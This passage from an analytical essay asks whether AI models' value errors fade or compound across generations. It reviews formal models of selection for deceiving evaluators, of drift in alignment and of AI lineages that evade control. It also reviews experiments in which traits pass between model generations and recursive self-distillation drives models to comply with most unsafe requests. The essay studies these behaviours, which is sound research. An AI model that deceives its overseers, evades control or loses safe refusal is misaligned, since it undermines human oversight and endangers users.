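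The first is about the scale. Economists often take the logarithm of wealth, but zero has no logarithm, and 8.4% of households reported having no assets after four years. Balboni and colleagues therefore divided assets by 1,000 and added 1 before taking the logarithm. Karlan and colleagues tried dividing by other numbers, and also used plain taka, and the threshold disappeared each time. Households at every starting level gained on average on some of these scales, and lost on average on another.

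A small example shows how this can happen. Four households each have 10,000 taka. One loses everything and the other three double their assets:

| Scale | Change for the household that loses everything | Change for each that doubles | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taka | −10,000 | +10,000 | +5,000 |
| log(taka/10,000 + 1) | −0.69 | +0.41 | +0.13 |
| log(taka/1,000 + 1) | −2.40 | +0.65 | −0.11 |
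| log(taka + 1) | −9.21 | +0.69 | −1.78 |

Whether these households became richer on average depends on how much weight the scale gives to the household that lost everything. All the scales are mathematically valid, but an unstable point that exists on only one of them is weak evidence of a threshold.

The other objection is that whether a household was above the threshold depended largely on where it lived. Balboni and colleagues calculated a household's assets after the gift by adding the typical local price of a cow to what the household already owned. In nearly half of the households' areas, that price alone was above the threshold of 9,309 taka, so even a household that had owned nothing counted as above it. Local cow prices accounted for about four times as much of the variation in who was above the threshold as households' own assets did. Areas with expensive cows also had better access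 to electricity, more educated people and less river erosion, and very poor households there grew richer faster even without a gift.

Among households that had owned nothing, Karlan and colleagues found that those above the threshold still did better in the long run. These households differed only in where they lived, so carts and sheds can't explain the result. Excluding three households that acquired land worth millions of taka cut the estimated long-run gap in assets by more than half and left it statistically insignificant, though gaps in consumption and earnings remained.

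Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) agreed in their reply, in *Why do people stay poor?*, that the position of the curve depends on the scale. They added that when households differ in unmeasured ways, neither its shape nor its position can show whether there is a trap. Suppose half of all households have a steady state of 2 and the other half have one of 10, and each household moves halfway to its own steady state in each period. Most households with a wealth of 3 will belong to the first group and fall to 2.5, while most with 7 will belong to the second and rise to 8.5. The averages suggest a threshold around 5, but no household has one. A household in the first group that was raised from 3 to 7 would fall back to 4.5 and then continue towards 2.

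Balboni and colleagues still think that some of the households were trapped. In their view, the best evidence comes from large random changes in wealth, comparison areas without the programme, and many years of observations. They also cite a test that counts how often households lose assets, which doesn't depend on the scale. Without a trap, the chance of a loss should rise steadily with wealth, and they say the test rejects this pattern both in areas with cheap cows and in areas with expensive ones. Karlan and colleagues found that this result depends on how one groups the households. They also found that, within each type of area, households on either side of the apparent thresholds did not diverge in the long run.

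The reply weakens the evidence on both sides. If the shape of the curve proves little, then neither the flat curves from the other programmes nor the S-shaped curve central to the original case for a trap is good evidence. There is good evidence that the programme made people richer on average, and Karlan and colleagues confirmed this. The case for a common threshold at 9,309 taka is now weak. Some households may still have thresholds of their own, but Balboni and colleagues say they can't tell which households were trapped or where those households live.

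David McKenzie, who wrote the sceptical review with Kraay, raised a different objection to the original study in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*. He pointed out that the high steady state was only about $800 and the low one about $410, so people in both were very poor. The threshold could therefore be real and still explain little about why people are poor.

### Which of these conditions lineages could meet

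Both debates began with an agreed unit, money, which lets economists compare people and countries. AI researchers have no such unit for a model's values. They can measure a single flaw, such as the share of answers in which a model flatters its user, but they would soon meet the same difficulty with zeros. If a model never sabotages its work in 1,000 tests, its true rate of sabotage could be zero or one in 2,000. If its successor sabotages its work twice in another 1,000 tests, the flaw could be new, its rate could have quadrupled, or both models could have the same rate and the difference could be luck. An estimate of *k* would depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about the first model.

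The economists also had many cases, with 98 countries in the convergence debate and thousands of households in the poverty-trap debate. Studying many lineages again means using small models.

Alignment researchers can control starting points more easily than economists can. Nobody can assign incomes to countries at random, and even in Bangladesh every household got a gift of about the same size. With small models, researchers could train flaws of different sizes into copies of the same model, assign them at random, and leave some copies without an added flaw for comparison.

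Finally, both debates had rival theories with different predictions. For lineages, some of the rivals would be:

| Theory | What should happen to the added flaws |
| --- | --- |
| All lineages have the same destination | Flaws of every size fade, and all lineages end up alike |
| Models copy their values perfectly | Every flaw keeps its original size |
| Good values have a basin with an edge | Small flaws fade, but flaws above a certain size persist or grow |
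| Each training method has its own destination | Flaws fade, but lineages trained by different methods stay apart |

To tell the last two theories apart, researchers would have to randomly assign both flaws and training methods. Otherwise, an apparent threshold could come from other differences between the groups, as it could have in Bangladesh, where households above and below the threshold often lived in different places.

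## What explicit but untested models of AI lineages can show

Researchers can reason carefully about lineages before anyone runs such experiments, by stating their assumptions as equations and working out what follows. Three papers from 2026 do this, one for AI systems that design their successors, one for models that train smaller models, and one for an economy that relies on AI work people can't fully check. The papers measure almost none of the numbers in their equations. Biologists and economists have long argued about what such models are good for.

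### The case for giving up precision

The biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a complete model of a few interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters. Some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, and nobody would understand the solution. He concluded that biologists have to give up generality, realism or precision. Many fishery biologists gave up generality to make exact predictions about particular populations, while physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted only that something would be larger in one kind of environment than in another.

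Even a flexible model contains false assumptions, and its results might depend on them. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share. For example, three quite different models all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions.

Levins also showed how agreement between models can mislead. Two models implied that species capable of faster growth have smaller populations on average. He traced both results to the same questionable feature, which is that one number sets both how fast a population grows and how fast it crashes when overcrowded. Adding some outside predation to the simpler model reverses the result.

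Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that generality, realism and precision can't always be varied independently, so there is no necessary trade-off. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends the trade-off as a practical one. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that a change can improve all three at once, but nobody can maximise all three. He added that extra detail can make a model less realistic. For example, a model that lists only zinc and magnesium looks more exact than the true statement that plants need nutrients, but it wrongly implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

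The economist Robert Sugden offered a different defence in *Credible Worlds* (2000), which treats a model as an imaginary world that could plausibly be real. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, people move only if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the city still becomes sharply segregated. Nobody measured the preferences Schelling assumed. But if his city seems like a place that could exist, it gives us some reason to suspect that mild preferences also contribute to segregation in real cities. The strength of that reason depends on how similar his city is to real ones, which is a matter of judgement.

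### Models that change colour

Paul Pfleiderer, who teaches finance at Stanford, worries about how people later use such models. He uses "chameleon" for a model whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it uncritically (*Chameleons*, Pfleiderer 2020). According to a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014), a chameleon often begins as a "bookshelf model", with terms that seem related to the real world and assumptions that aren't absurd enough to dismiss at once. When somebody questions the assumptions, its defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, that the assumptions are standard, or that every model deserves equal standing until a definitive test.

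Pfleiderer thinks models can be immensely useful for developing intuitions, but that a model is "nothing more than an argument" from assumptions to conclusions (quoted in himaginary, 2014, *カメレオン*). Levins would probably have agreed. He held that a model can't be verified directly and should be judged by whether it produces good, testable hypotheses. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Levins was defending the building of models and Pfleiderer was criticising how they are used.

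### Programs on a tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, and its lineage is very unlikely ever to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors. People don't control these probabilities, but they do control a program's fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to its descendants.

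Fitness doesn't have to increase in this model. It can fall towards zero if each program can design only one successor and each successor is worse than the last. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one that can only make more copies. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached, and the fitter ones crowd out the rest. If copies of one locked program double in each generation while copies of another grow by half, the first outnumber the second by about 315 to 1 after 20 generations. Eventually almost every program is a locked copy, so fitness converges largely because most programs have stopped designing anything new.

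Even then, the mix of programs never settles. Every generation occupies a new level of the tree, so no program from one generation appears in the next. This is partly due to labelling, because each locked copy counts as a new program even though it behaves exactly like its predecessor. If we described the state by behaviour instead, a locked program would be a fixed point.

Harris then asks when selection favours deception. He assumes that fitness is the sum of a reward for real usefulness and a reward for fooling human evaluators. If the locking conditions hold and programs can come arbitrarily close to the maximum of both rewards at once, both rise to their maximum. The condition about reaching both maxima matters a great deal. Suppose these are the reachable programs:

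| Program | Reward for usefulness | Reward for deception | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Program A takes over and deception disappears, even though evaluators reward it. If a fourth program could score 10 and 3, it would take over instead, and deception would reach its maximum. Harris points out that the condition doesn't follow automatically, but he omits it from his abstract, where he writes that "evolution will select for deception" if deception adds to fitness. Such omissions can start to turn a bookshelf model into a chameleon.

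He did not compare any of this with data on AI systems. The virus experiments he cites support an older biological model with reversible mutations. He lists what the tree leaves out, including communication between AI systems, responses to human behaviour, and the reuse or merging of earlier systems. The last is common in AI development, where a new model often learns from the outputs of several older ones.

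Data can show that a theorem doesn't apply to a system, even though they can't refute the theorem itself. Harris tentatively suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement would reduce selection for deceiving people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. Researchers could try this with small models. Fallible human judges would choose which models get successors in some lineages, and automated scores would determine this in others. If deception of people spread equally fast in both groups, the theorem would be a poor guide to those lineages.

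### Repeated distillation

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, ask what happens to safe refusal if each student becomes the next teacher. They describe a model by the probability *R* that it answers an ordinary request and the probability *S* that it refuses a hazardous one, and combine these into a measure of how well it tells the two apart:

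K = ln[R/(1 − R)] + ln[S/(1 − S)]

A model that refuses at random has a K of zero. One that refuses 85% of hazardous requests and answers 85% of ordinary ones has a K of about 3.47. The prediction is that K stays the same when developers make a model more or less inclined to refuse. The formula alone doesn't imply this, because any pair of probabilities gives some value of K. If K does stay the same, a model with a K of 3.47 that becomes cautious enough to refuse 95% of hazardous requests should answer only about 63% of ordinary ones.

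Du and colleagues checked this against another team's published experiment on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model with an adjustable tendency to refuse. They read 12 points off a graph for each of two versions:

| Version of the model | Average K | Range of K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without harmless requests that resemble hazardous ones | 3.47 | 3.21 to 3.77 |
| Trained with them | 4.47 | 3.31 to 4.93 |

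K is fairly constant in the version plotted in the main text. In the other version, in the supplement, it is highest at middling levels of caution and lower at both ends, which doesn't look like random scatter. Even a perfect fit would be little evidence for the physics-based derivation, because a simple detector that gives each request a danger score would also have a constant K if the scores for ordinary and hazardous requests followed logistic curves of the same width.

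The claims about lineages come from a further equation. When the teacher's influence on the student is weak, K changes from one generation to the next roughly as follows:

K(next) = (1 − a)K + 4γ(R + S − 1)

Here *a* is the share of the teacher's K that the student lacks before distillation because it is smaller, and γ is how strongly distillation pulls the student towards the teacher. Du and colleagues show that there are three regimes. The outcome depends on the ratio of *a* to γ and on the student's lean, meaning how often it would answer if it couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart. The examples below use their equations with invented values:

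| Student's lean | Size of *a* | What happens to a positive K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers 50% of requests | 1.5γ | fades to zero |
| Answers 50% of requests | 0.5γ | approaches about 7.7 |
| Answers 95% of requests | 0.3γ | fades to zero from below about 5, otherwise approaches about 13 |

The last row describes a basin of attraction with an edge, meaning that a lineage retains safe refusal only if its first teacher is good enough. This regime requires the student to answer, or to refuse, at least 79% of requests by default. That condition isn't far-fetched, since a model without safety training might well answer nearly everything.

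Whether the Llama model, at 3.47, is above the threshold depends on *a* and γ, which nobody has measured for this model. If *a* is 0.3γ, the model is below the threshold and its descendants would lose the ability to refuse safely, but if *a* is 0.2γ, the threshold falls below 3 and the model is above it.

The threshold also depends on an assumption about where students come from. Du and colleagues treat a student as its teacher with some internal parts removed, so a better teacher has a better student even before distillation. Developers often start with a separately trained student instead. If every student starts with the same K₀, whatever its teacher, the rule becomes

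K(next) = K₀ + 4γ(R + S − 1)

With the lean held constant, this is a contraction with a factor of at most γ, which Du and colleagues assume is much smaller than 1. The threshold disappears, and every lineage ends up with a K close to K₀. Their argument that the three regimes hold more generally doesn't cover this case. Weak influence is a questionable assumption too, since distillation is usually meant to make the student imitate the teacher closely.

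Du and colleagues describe their model as "directly supported" by the Llama experiment. The experiment supports the claim about adjusting a single model, with exceptions, but it can't support the claims about generations because it involved no distillation.

Those claims are testable, though. Researchers could measure K in a student before and after distillation and calculate γ from the change. If the teacher gets 85% of both kinds of request right and distillation raises the student's K by 0.28, γ is 0.1. They could then predict K for later generations and compare the predictions with K measured in chains of distilled models. The equation would fail if K kept changing without levelling off, or if lineages that started on opposite sides of a calculated threshold ended up the same.

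### An alignment level of 0.8

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making many kinds of work very cheap, while checking the results remains limited by people's time and experience. They call the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can affordably check the measurability gap, Δm. Alignment, τ, is a number from 0 to 1 that changes at the rate

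(1 − τ)T − τηΔm

where *T* is the share of people's time that goes to steering and checking AI systems, η is how strongly the gap makes alignment drift, and Δm is positive. Gains and losses balance when

τ = T/(T + ηΔm)

With T = 1 and ηΔm = 0.25, alignment settles at 1/1.25 = 0.8. At that level, oversight adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per unit of time and drift removes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

The meaning of τ = 0.8 is unclear. Catalini and colleagues multiply 1 − τ by the amount of unchecked AI work to calculate how much harmful output enters the economy, and describe 1 − τ as the degree to which AI systems have drifted from human intent. So 0.8 could mean that one system in five works against its users, or that every system is slightly biased, and these situations call for very different responses. Catalini and colleagues propose no test to measure τ in a real system, and they don't estimate η.

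The result also depends on the unit of time. *T* is a share, so it is the same in years or months. But a drift of 0.25 per year is about 0.02 per month, and putting the monthly figure into the formula gives an alignment of 0.98. The formula contains a hidden number, the amount of correction that full-time oversight achieves in one unit of time, which Catalini and colleagues set to 1.

T = 1 isn't a sustainable choice even within the model. *T*, other work and practice add up to 1, so T = 1 means that people do nothing but oversee AI. In another of the equations, people gain the experience they need for checking only through other work and practice. With neither, their experience decays and checking becomes unaffordable for any task whose results take time to appear. Suppose η is 1, AI can do 75% of tasks cheaply and people can initially check 50%. The gap then grows from 0.25 to 0.75 as experience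 disappears, and the alignment level falls from 0.8 towards 0.57.

Earlier in the same work, Catalini and colleagues give a different equation for alignment, in which safety work and human data add to alignment and the gap subtracts from it, but neither effect depends on the current level of alignment, τ. If the inputs are constant and the gains exceed the losses, τ rises until it reaches 1. Otherwise it falls to 0. The steady state between 0 and 1 exists only because the later equation makes gains weaker as τ approaches 1 and losses weaker as it approaches 0. Both equations are possible, but Catalini and colleagues offer no data to choose between them.

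The cited experiments, in which AI models deceived people or resisted shutdown, show that a model's behaviour can depart from what people want, but they don't test either equation. If researchers agreed on a way to measure τ, they could easily check one prediction, that without oversight and with a constant gap, alignment should decay exponentially. At ηΔm = 0.25 it would halve about every 2.8 units of time. A sudden collapse, or a decline that stopped well above zero, would count against the later equation.

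### What the disagreements reveal

The three models give different answers to the question of whether a lineage settles down:

| Model | State | What settles | Assumption behind the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harris | The mix of programs | Average fitness, under conditions; never the mix | No program ever recurs |
| Du and colleagues | K and the lean towards answering or refusing | K, sometimes at a level that depends on the first teacher | A student starts with a fixed share of its teacher's K |
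| Catalini and colleagues | One number for alignment | Alignment, at the same level from any start | Gains weaken near 1 and losses weaken near 0 |

These results don't contradict each other mathematically, because each follows from its own assumptions. It is therefore more useful to ask which assumptions fit a particular lineage than which model is right about lineages in general. Some assumptions are easy to check. For example, developers know whether they cut a student out of its teacher or trained it separately, and that may be enough to determine whether Du and colleagues' threshold could apply.

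A fourth model shows how much the result can depend on one assumption. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also study selection among AI lineages, but they assume that people help AI systems recover after failures. Copies of an AI system share the same technology, so they can all fail together. If people then prefer to restore systems that have helped them, selection can favour helping people even though helping slows a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times.

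Suppose one lineage only copies itself and doubles in each normal generation, while another also helps people and grows by a factor of 1.8. In every fifth generation both fail, and people restore the helpful lineage to half its previous size and the other to a tenth. Over five generations, the helpful lineage grows by a factor of 1.8⁴ × 0.5, or about 5.2, and the other by 2⁴ × 0.1 = 1.6. But if people can't tell the lineages apart and restore both to 30%, the helpful lineage grows by a factor of about 3.1 and the other by 4.8, so selection favours the one that doesn't help people.

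In Harris's deception result, AI systems gain an advantage by fooling evaluators. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping people gives AI systems an advantage only if people can recognise the help and the systems still need people. Lo and Zhao also find that strong penalties combined with unreliable evaluation can favour systems that merely appear aligned or evade control. The outcomes in both models depend partly on how accurately people can judge AI systems, which researchers can measure.

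Levins would also look for a conclusion that the models share. In all three main models, good properties can disappear if nothing actively preserves them. Fitness can fall in Harris's model when there are no locked copies, K fades in Du and colleagues' model when γ is zero, and alignment decays in Catalini and colleagues' model when *T* is zero. This shared result is less robust than it seems, because two of the models have decay built into their assumptions. Du and colleagues assume that students start with less ability than their teachers, and Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment drifts whenever there is a gap. Similarly, Levins's two population models gave the same result because of a feature they shared.

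### When equations help and when they mislead

Harris's equations replace the claim "Evolution will favour deceptive AI", which sounds like a law, with a list of conditions. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now say which condition they reject. Equations that make conditions explicit in this way reduce false precision. They can be useful even if every condition turns out to be false, because the verbal claim alone gave no way to find that out. Goertzel's metagoal was likewise open to correction because he had written it as an inequality.

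Equations add false precision when they turn an undefined quantity into a number, or when evidence for one part of a model lends credibility to another part that nobody has tested. The risk is greatest when people use the result to make decisions. Catalini and colleagues propose limiting the amount of AI work in use to

X/[(1 − τ)(1 − s)]

where *X* is the amount of harmful output that society will accept and *s* is the share of AI work that people can check. If half the work is checkable, an alignment of 0.8 allows 10X and an alignment of 0.9 allows 20X. A company could double its use of AI because somebody had revised τ by 0.1, though nobody knows how to measure τ even to the nearest 0.5.

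The abstract also states that the present arrangement, in which people oversee AI, "is dynamically unstable". This unconditional wording makes an assumption about the economy sound like a finding. The paper goes on to advise companies, investors and governments, and much of this advice is sensible. Making companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause, for example, doesn't require a formula for alignment. But the equations provide little independent support for the advice, because they are built on the assumption that more oversight improves alignment.

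One way to catch false precision is to vary the unmeasured numbers within a range that nobody can rule out. In Catalini and colleagues' later equation, more oversight improves alignment whatever the value of η, provided the gap stays the same. Levins preferred this kind of imprecise prediction. Varying the numbers overturns both the permission to double the use of AI and the conclusion that the Llama model's descendants will lose their ability to refuse.

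## Measuring whether errors shrink or grow across generations of models

In 2026 researchers began to train short lineages of small language models and measure a trait in every generation. In one experiment, a planted preference faded over ten generations. In another, models that had refused dangerous requests ended up answering nearly all of them. The experiments used different update rules, and none let a model correct its successor. They therefore don't settle whether errors in values shrink, but their methods make a proper test possible.

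### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned a copy (trained it further on a small set of examples) until it named the owl whenever asked to choose an animal. This copy, the teacher, then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers. The team threw away every reply that contained anything except digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy generated the numbers for the next one, and so on to the tenth generation, so only the teacher was trained on text about owls.

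Models can pick up a trait from such data, an effect called subliminal learning, but earlier experiments had covered only one generation. Vo and colleagues ran three lineages and measured each generation in two ways. They asked 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also used a probe to measure how far the numbers a model computes internally had moved from the original model's, in the direction that the owl-preferring teachers moved. For each lineage, they calculated that direction from the other two lineages' teachers.

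| Measurement | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe, as a share of the teacher's value | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so the preference had clearly survived. The published figures imply that, after the first generation, the share of owl answers shrank to 0.90 times its previous value each generation, on average, and the probe reading shrank to 0.97 times. The contraction factor *k* would therefore depend on which measure was used.

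The loss also slowed down. The probe kept 95.5% of its value per generation up to the fifth and 98.5% after that. Vo and colleagues fitted a power law, in which every doubling of the number of generations costs about 7%. Fitted to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three almost exactly, and it implies that the trait keeps fading towards zero, ever more slowly. But the simple rule from earlier, with k = 0.75 and b = 0.14, fits nearly as well. Its fixed point is 0.56, where the fading stops. (This second curve isn't theirs, and it had the advantage of using data from all ten generations.)

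| Generation | Measured | Power law | k = 0.75, b = 0.14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
| 9 | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.574 |
| 100 | | 0.45 | 0.56 |

If the trait's strength is approaching 0.56, *k* is 0.75. If it is approaching zero, the trait retains about 99% of its strength per generation by the tenth, and that share is still rising. Vo and colleagues accept that ten generations are too few to distinguish a slow decay to zero from a decay that levels off above it.

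They also found that a model's answers don't fully describe its state. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher that mostly replied in words passed on nothing measurable. The team picked two of its three main teachers because so much of their output passed the filter, so the rates describe these lineages and not a typical one. Two other teams found that subliminal learning works reliably only with a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Vo and colleagues also used it, so their results may not carry over to full training.

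### When answers and internal measurements disagree

Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. When they removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the probe was still positive on all 20 questions, at about 27% of the teachers' value. They say the simplest explanation is that the models had learned to express the preference only in the setting they were trained in.

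To check that the preference was still there, they took the difference between a tenth-generation model's internal numbers and the original model's, and added a large amount of it to the original model. Without the system prompt, the original then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. Doing the same with models from two lineages that didn't carry the trait produced no mentions of owls. The experiment shows that the difference carries the preference. But the amount added was nearly as large as the model's own activity at that point in the network, so the result doesn't show that the tenth-generation model would ever act on the preference without the prompt.

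A larger disagreement of this kind appeared after a single round of fine-tuning. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. (He teaches at Stanford, and is not the Jared Kaplan of Anthropic quoted earlier.) He then asked unrelated questions about whether the model would take resources or powers that its task didn't need, with and without letting it reason in writing first. The table gives the change in acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

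| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Measurements of the model's internals also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. When the model reasoned before answering, most of the change did not show up in its answers. Even meaningless filler in place of the reasoning seemed to hide roughly half as much of the change, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

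With reasoning on, the model looks unaffected until harmful answers make up somewhere between 75% and 90% of the data, and then it changes. This apparent threshold is absent when the same weights are tested with reasoning off. A team that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, could mistake a property of its test for the edge of a basin.

### Does fading mean correction?

Each generation in the owl experiment started as a copy of the same original model, which had no preference for owls, and acquired only part of its predecessor's preference. No model had information that it was training a successor, and none acted to remove the preference. The preference tended towards zero because the researchers restarted from the original model each time. That model played much the same role as the fixed reference data in Zhao and colleagues' proof.

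A good trait might fade in the same way. Suppose developers train a model to admit its mistakes, the original model lacks this habit, and the habit spreads as weakly as the owl preference did. By the tenth generation, the models would admit only about a fifth as many mistakes as the first trained model did. A flaw in the original model wouldn't fade at all, because every fresh copy would have it. To distinguish correction from loss, researchers could plant a desirable trait and an undesirable one of equal strength, neither present in the original model. Equally fast fading would indicate that copying is merely imperfect, while faster fading of the undesirable trait would indicate that something is correcting it.

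Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a wider range of traits but didn't include this control. They planted seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and general misalignment, in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Each successor started from the original model and learned from its predecessor's answers or documents. Another AI model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

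Traits mostly faded or persisted, in some cases for 20 cycles. They grew in only 12 of 270 trials with documents, and growth in the trials with chat answers was fragile. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Repeating the later training with new random seeds reproduced that growth in none of ten attempts, and the growth of flattery in five of ten. When a trait grew, the model's output often degenerated into short repetitive phrases or strings of emojis.

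The mathematical word in the title is a little too strong. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which fits traits that persist but not traits that keep fading. The definition of amplification can also miss slow growth. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. A score that starts at 20 and grows by 5% per cycle reaches only 32.6 after ten cycles, so it wouldn't count.

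### Growth when training continues from the last model

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the other from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, they grew in only one configuration and stopped growing after the second cycle. The models trained continuously also stayed fairly coherent, so their developers would have had less warning of the change.

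Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that preference training rarely changes the values a model has already acquired. They attributed this to standard datasets, in which the favoured and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they deliberately made those values differ, preference training did change the models. Roe and colleagues' procedure also creates a contrast in every cycle, which could explain why the two studies seem to conflict.

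The most worrying growth comes from self-distillation. A model answers requests with an extra remark attached, and training makes its answers without the remark resemble those with it. The updated model then supplies the answers for the next round. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tried several remarks, one of which was just the word "Excellent", and used 20 harmful requests that the initial models had all refused or answered safely.

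They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. Qwen3 14B complied with 31% of them before the training and 97% after it. For Phi-4 14B, the figure rose from 26% to 94%. The remark "I like owls" had a similar effect, but "Do not help with my request" didn't make the models less safe. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64% with a simulated user who praised the model's refusals.

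Harmless prompts could also produce this effect, but not when chosen at random. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a method that picks the harmless prompts most likely to push the model towards unsafe answers, compliance rose to as much as 83%. They suspect that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training has its effect, and that repetition amplifies the change.

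These figures are limited evidence about lineages. Each round is a small update to one model, so a "generation" here is a much smaller change than a new model. The reported scores come from the point in training where compliance peaked on a separate set of questions, excluding models that gave more than 5% nonsense answers. They show how unsafe a model can become during training, but with enough further training, the models' answers degenerate.

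| Experiment | Each round starts from | Training signal | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vo and colleagues | the original model | predecessor's filtered numbers | trait fades slowly |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | the original model | predecessor's answers or documents | trait fades or persists |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | the original model | predecessor's answers favoured over the original's | little growth |
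| Roe and colleagues, preferences | the predecessor | predecessor's answers favoured over the original's | trait often grows |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | the predecessor | its own answers with an added remark | unsafe compliance grows |

The two preference experiments make the cleanest comparison because they differ in little except the starting point. They suggest that restarting limits growth. AI companies both train new models from scratch, partly on text that earlier models wrote, and keep updating existing ones.

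None of the growth shows that *k* is above 1, because errors also rise when *k* is 1 and every round adds new error. If every round adds 5 points, two lineages that start at 10 and 20 will be at 60 and 70 after ten rounds, still 10 points apart. Errors compound only if the gap widens, so testing for compounding requires lineages with different starting errors. The gap can also close because scores have a maximum. If two lineages start out complying with 20% and 60% of unsafe requests and both end up at 97%, the gap has vanished, as it would in a contraction, but both lineages are unsafe.

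### Clusters of values in successive releases

Researchers can also compare values across generations of commercial models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten scales from a psychological theory of basic human values, such as achievement, tradition and security. They placed about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey on the same scales. Most of the leading models were close to one another and outside the range of the countries in the survey. The researchers report that later models' answers form tighter clusters than earlier models' in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and they describe this as crystallisation around a "stable internal attractor".

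A tight cluster means that a model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. It doesn't show what values the model's successors would have if something disturbed its own. To establish a basin, one would need models that started with different values, or whose values someone had deliberately shifted, and evidence that their successors moved toward the cluster. These releases provide neither. Their developers changed the data, methods and model size each time. Companies that use similar text and user feedback would also produce similar models even if nothing corrected later generations whose values had drifted.

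Zhang and colleagues' own results also count against a fixed destination. They write that updates "continuously reposition the crystal rather than locking it in place". The spread of answers doesn't consistently shrink either. They report a spread of 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the prompt shifted seven of the ten values. The model returns to its usual answers when the prompt is removed, but only because its weights never changed.

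### A test with pairs of lineages

For a proper test, researchers need to define the state and the distance between states before anyone trains a model. Bhatia and colleagues give an example of a defined state: the probabilities that a model supports, opposes or stays neutral on each of 11 topics, estimated from 550 questions. For successor alignment, the state could be the share of unacceptable answers on several separate sets of questions, such as Kaplan's on self-interest and on accepting oversight. Researchers would measure these shares with reasoning on and off, and the distance would be a weighted sum of the differences, with the weights fixed in advance. SAHOO's drift index would be unsuitable because it counts a longer answer as drift. A single overall score can also mislead. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of misalignment didn't change, although the share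 of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points.

To check how much the scores vary by chance, Kaplan measured every model twice and compared the results. With 30 basic questions, each in six wordings, he could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered acceptably, and of 6.5 to 11 points in more variable models. Halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

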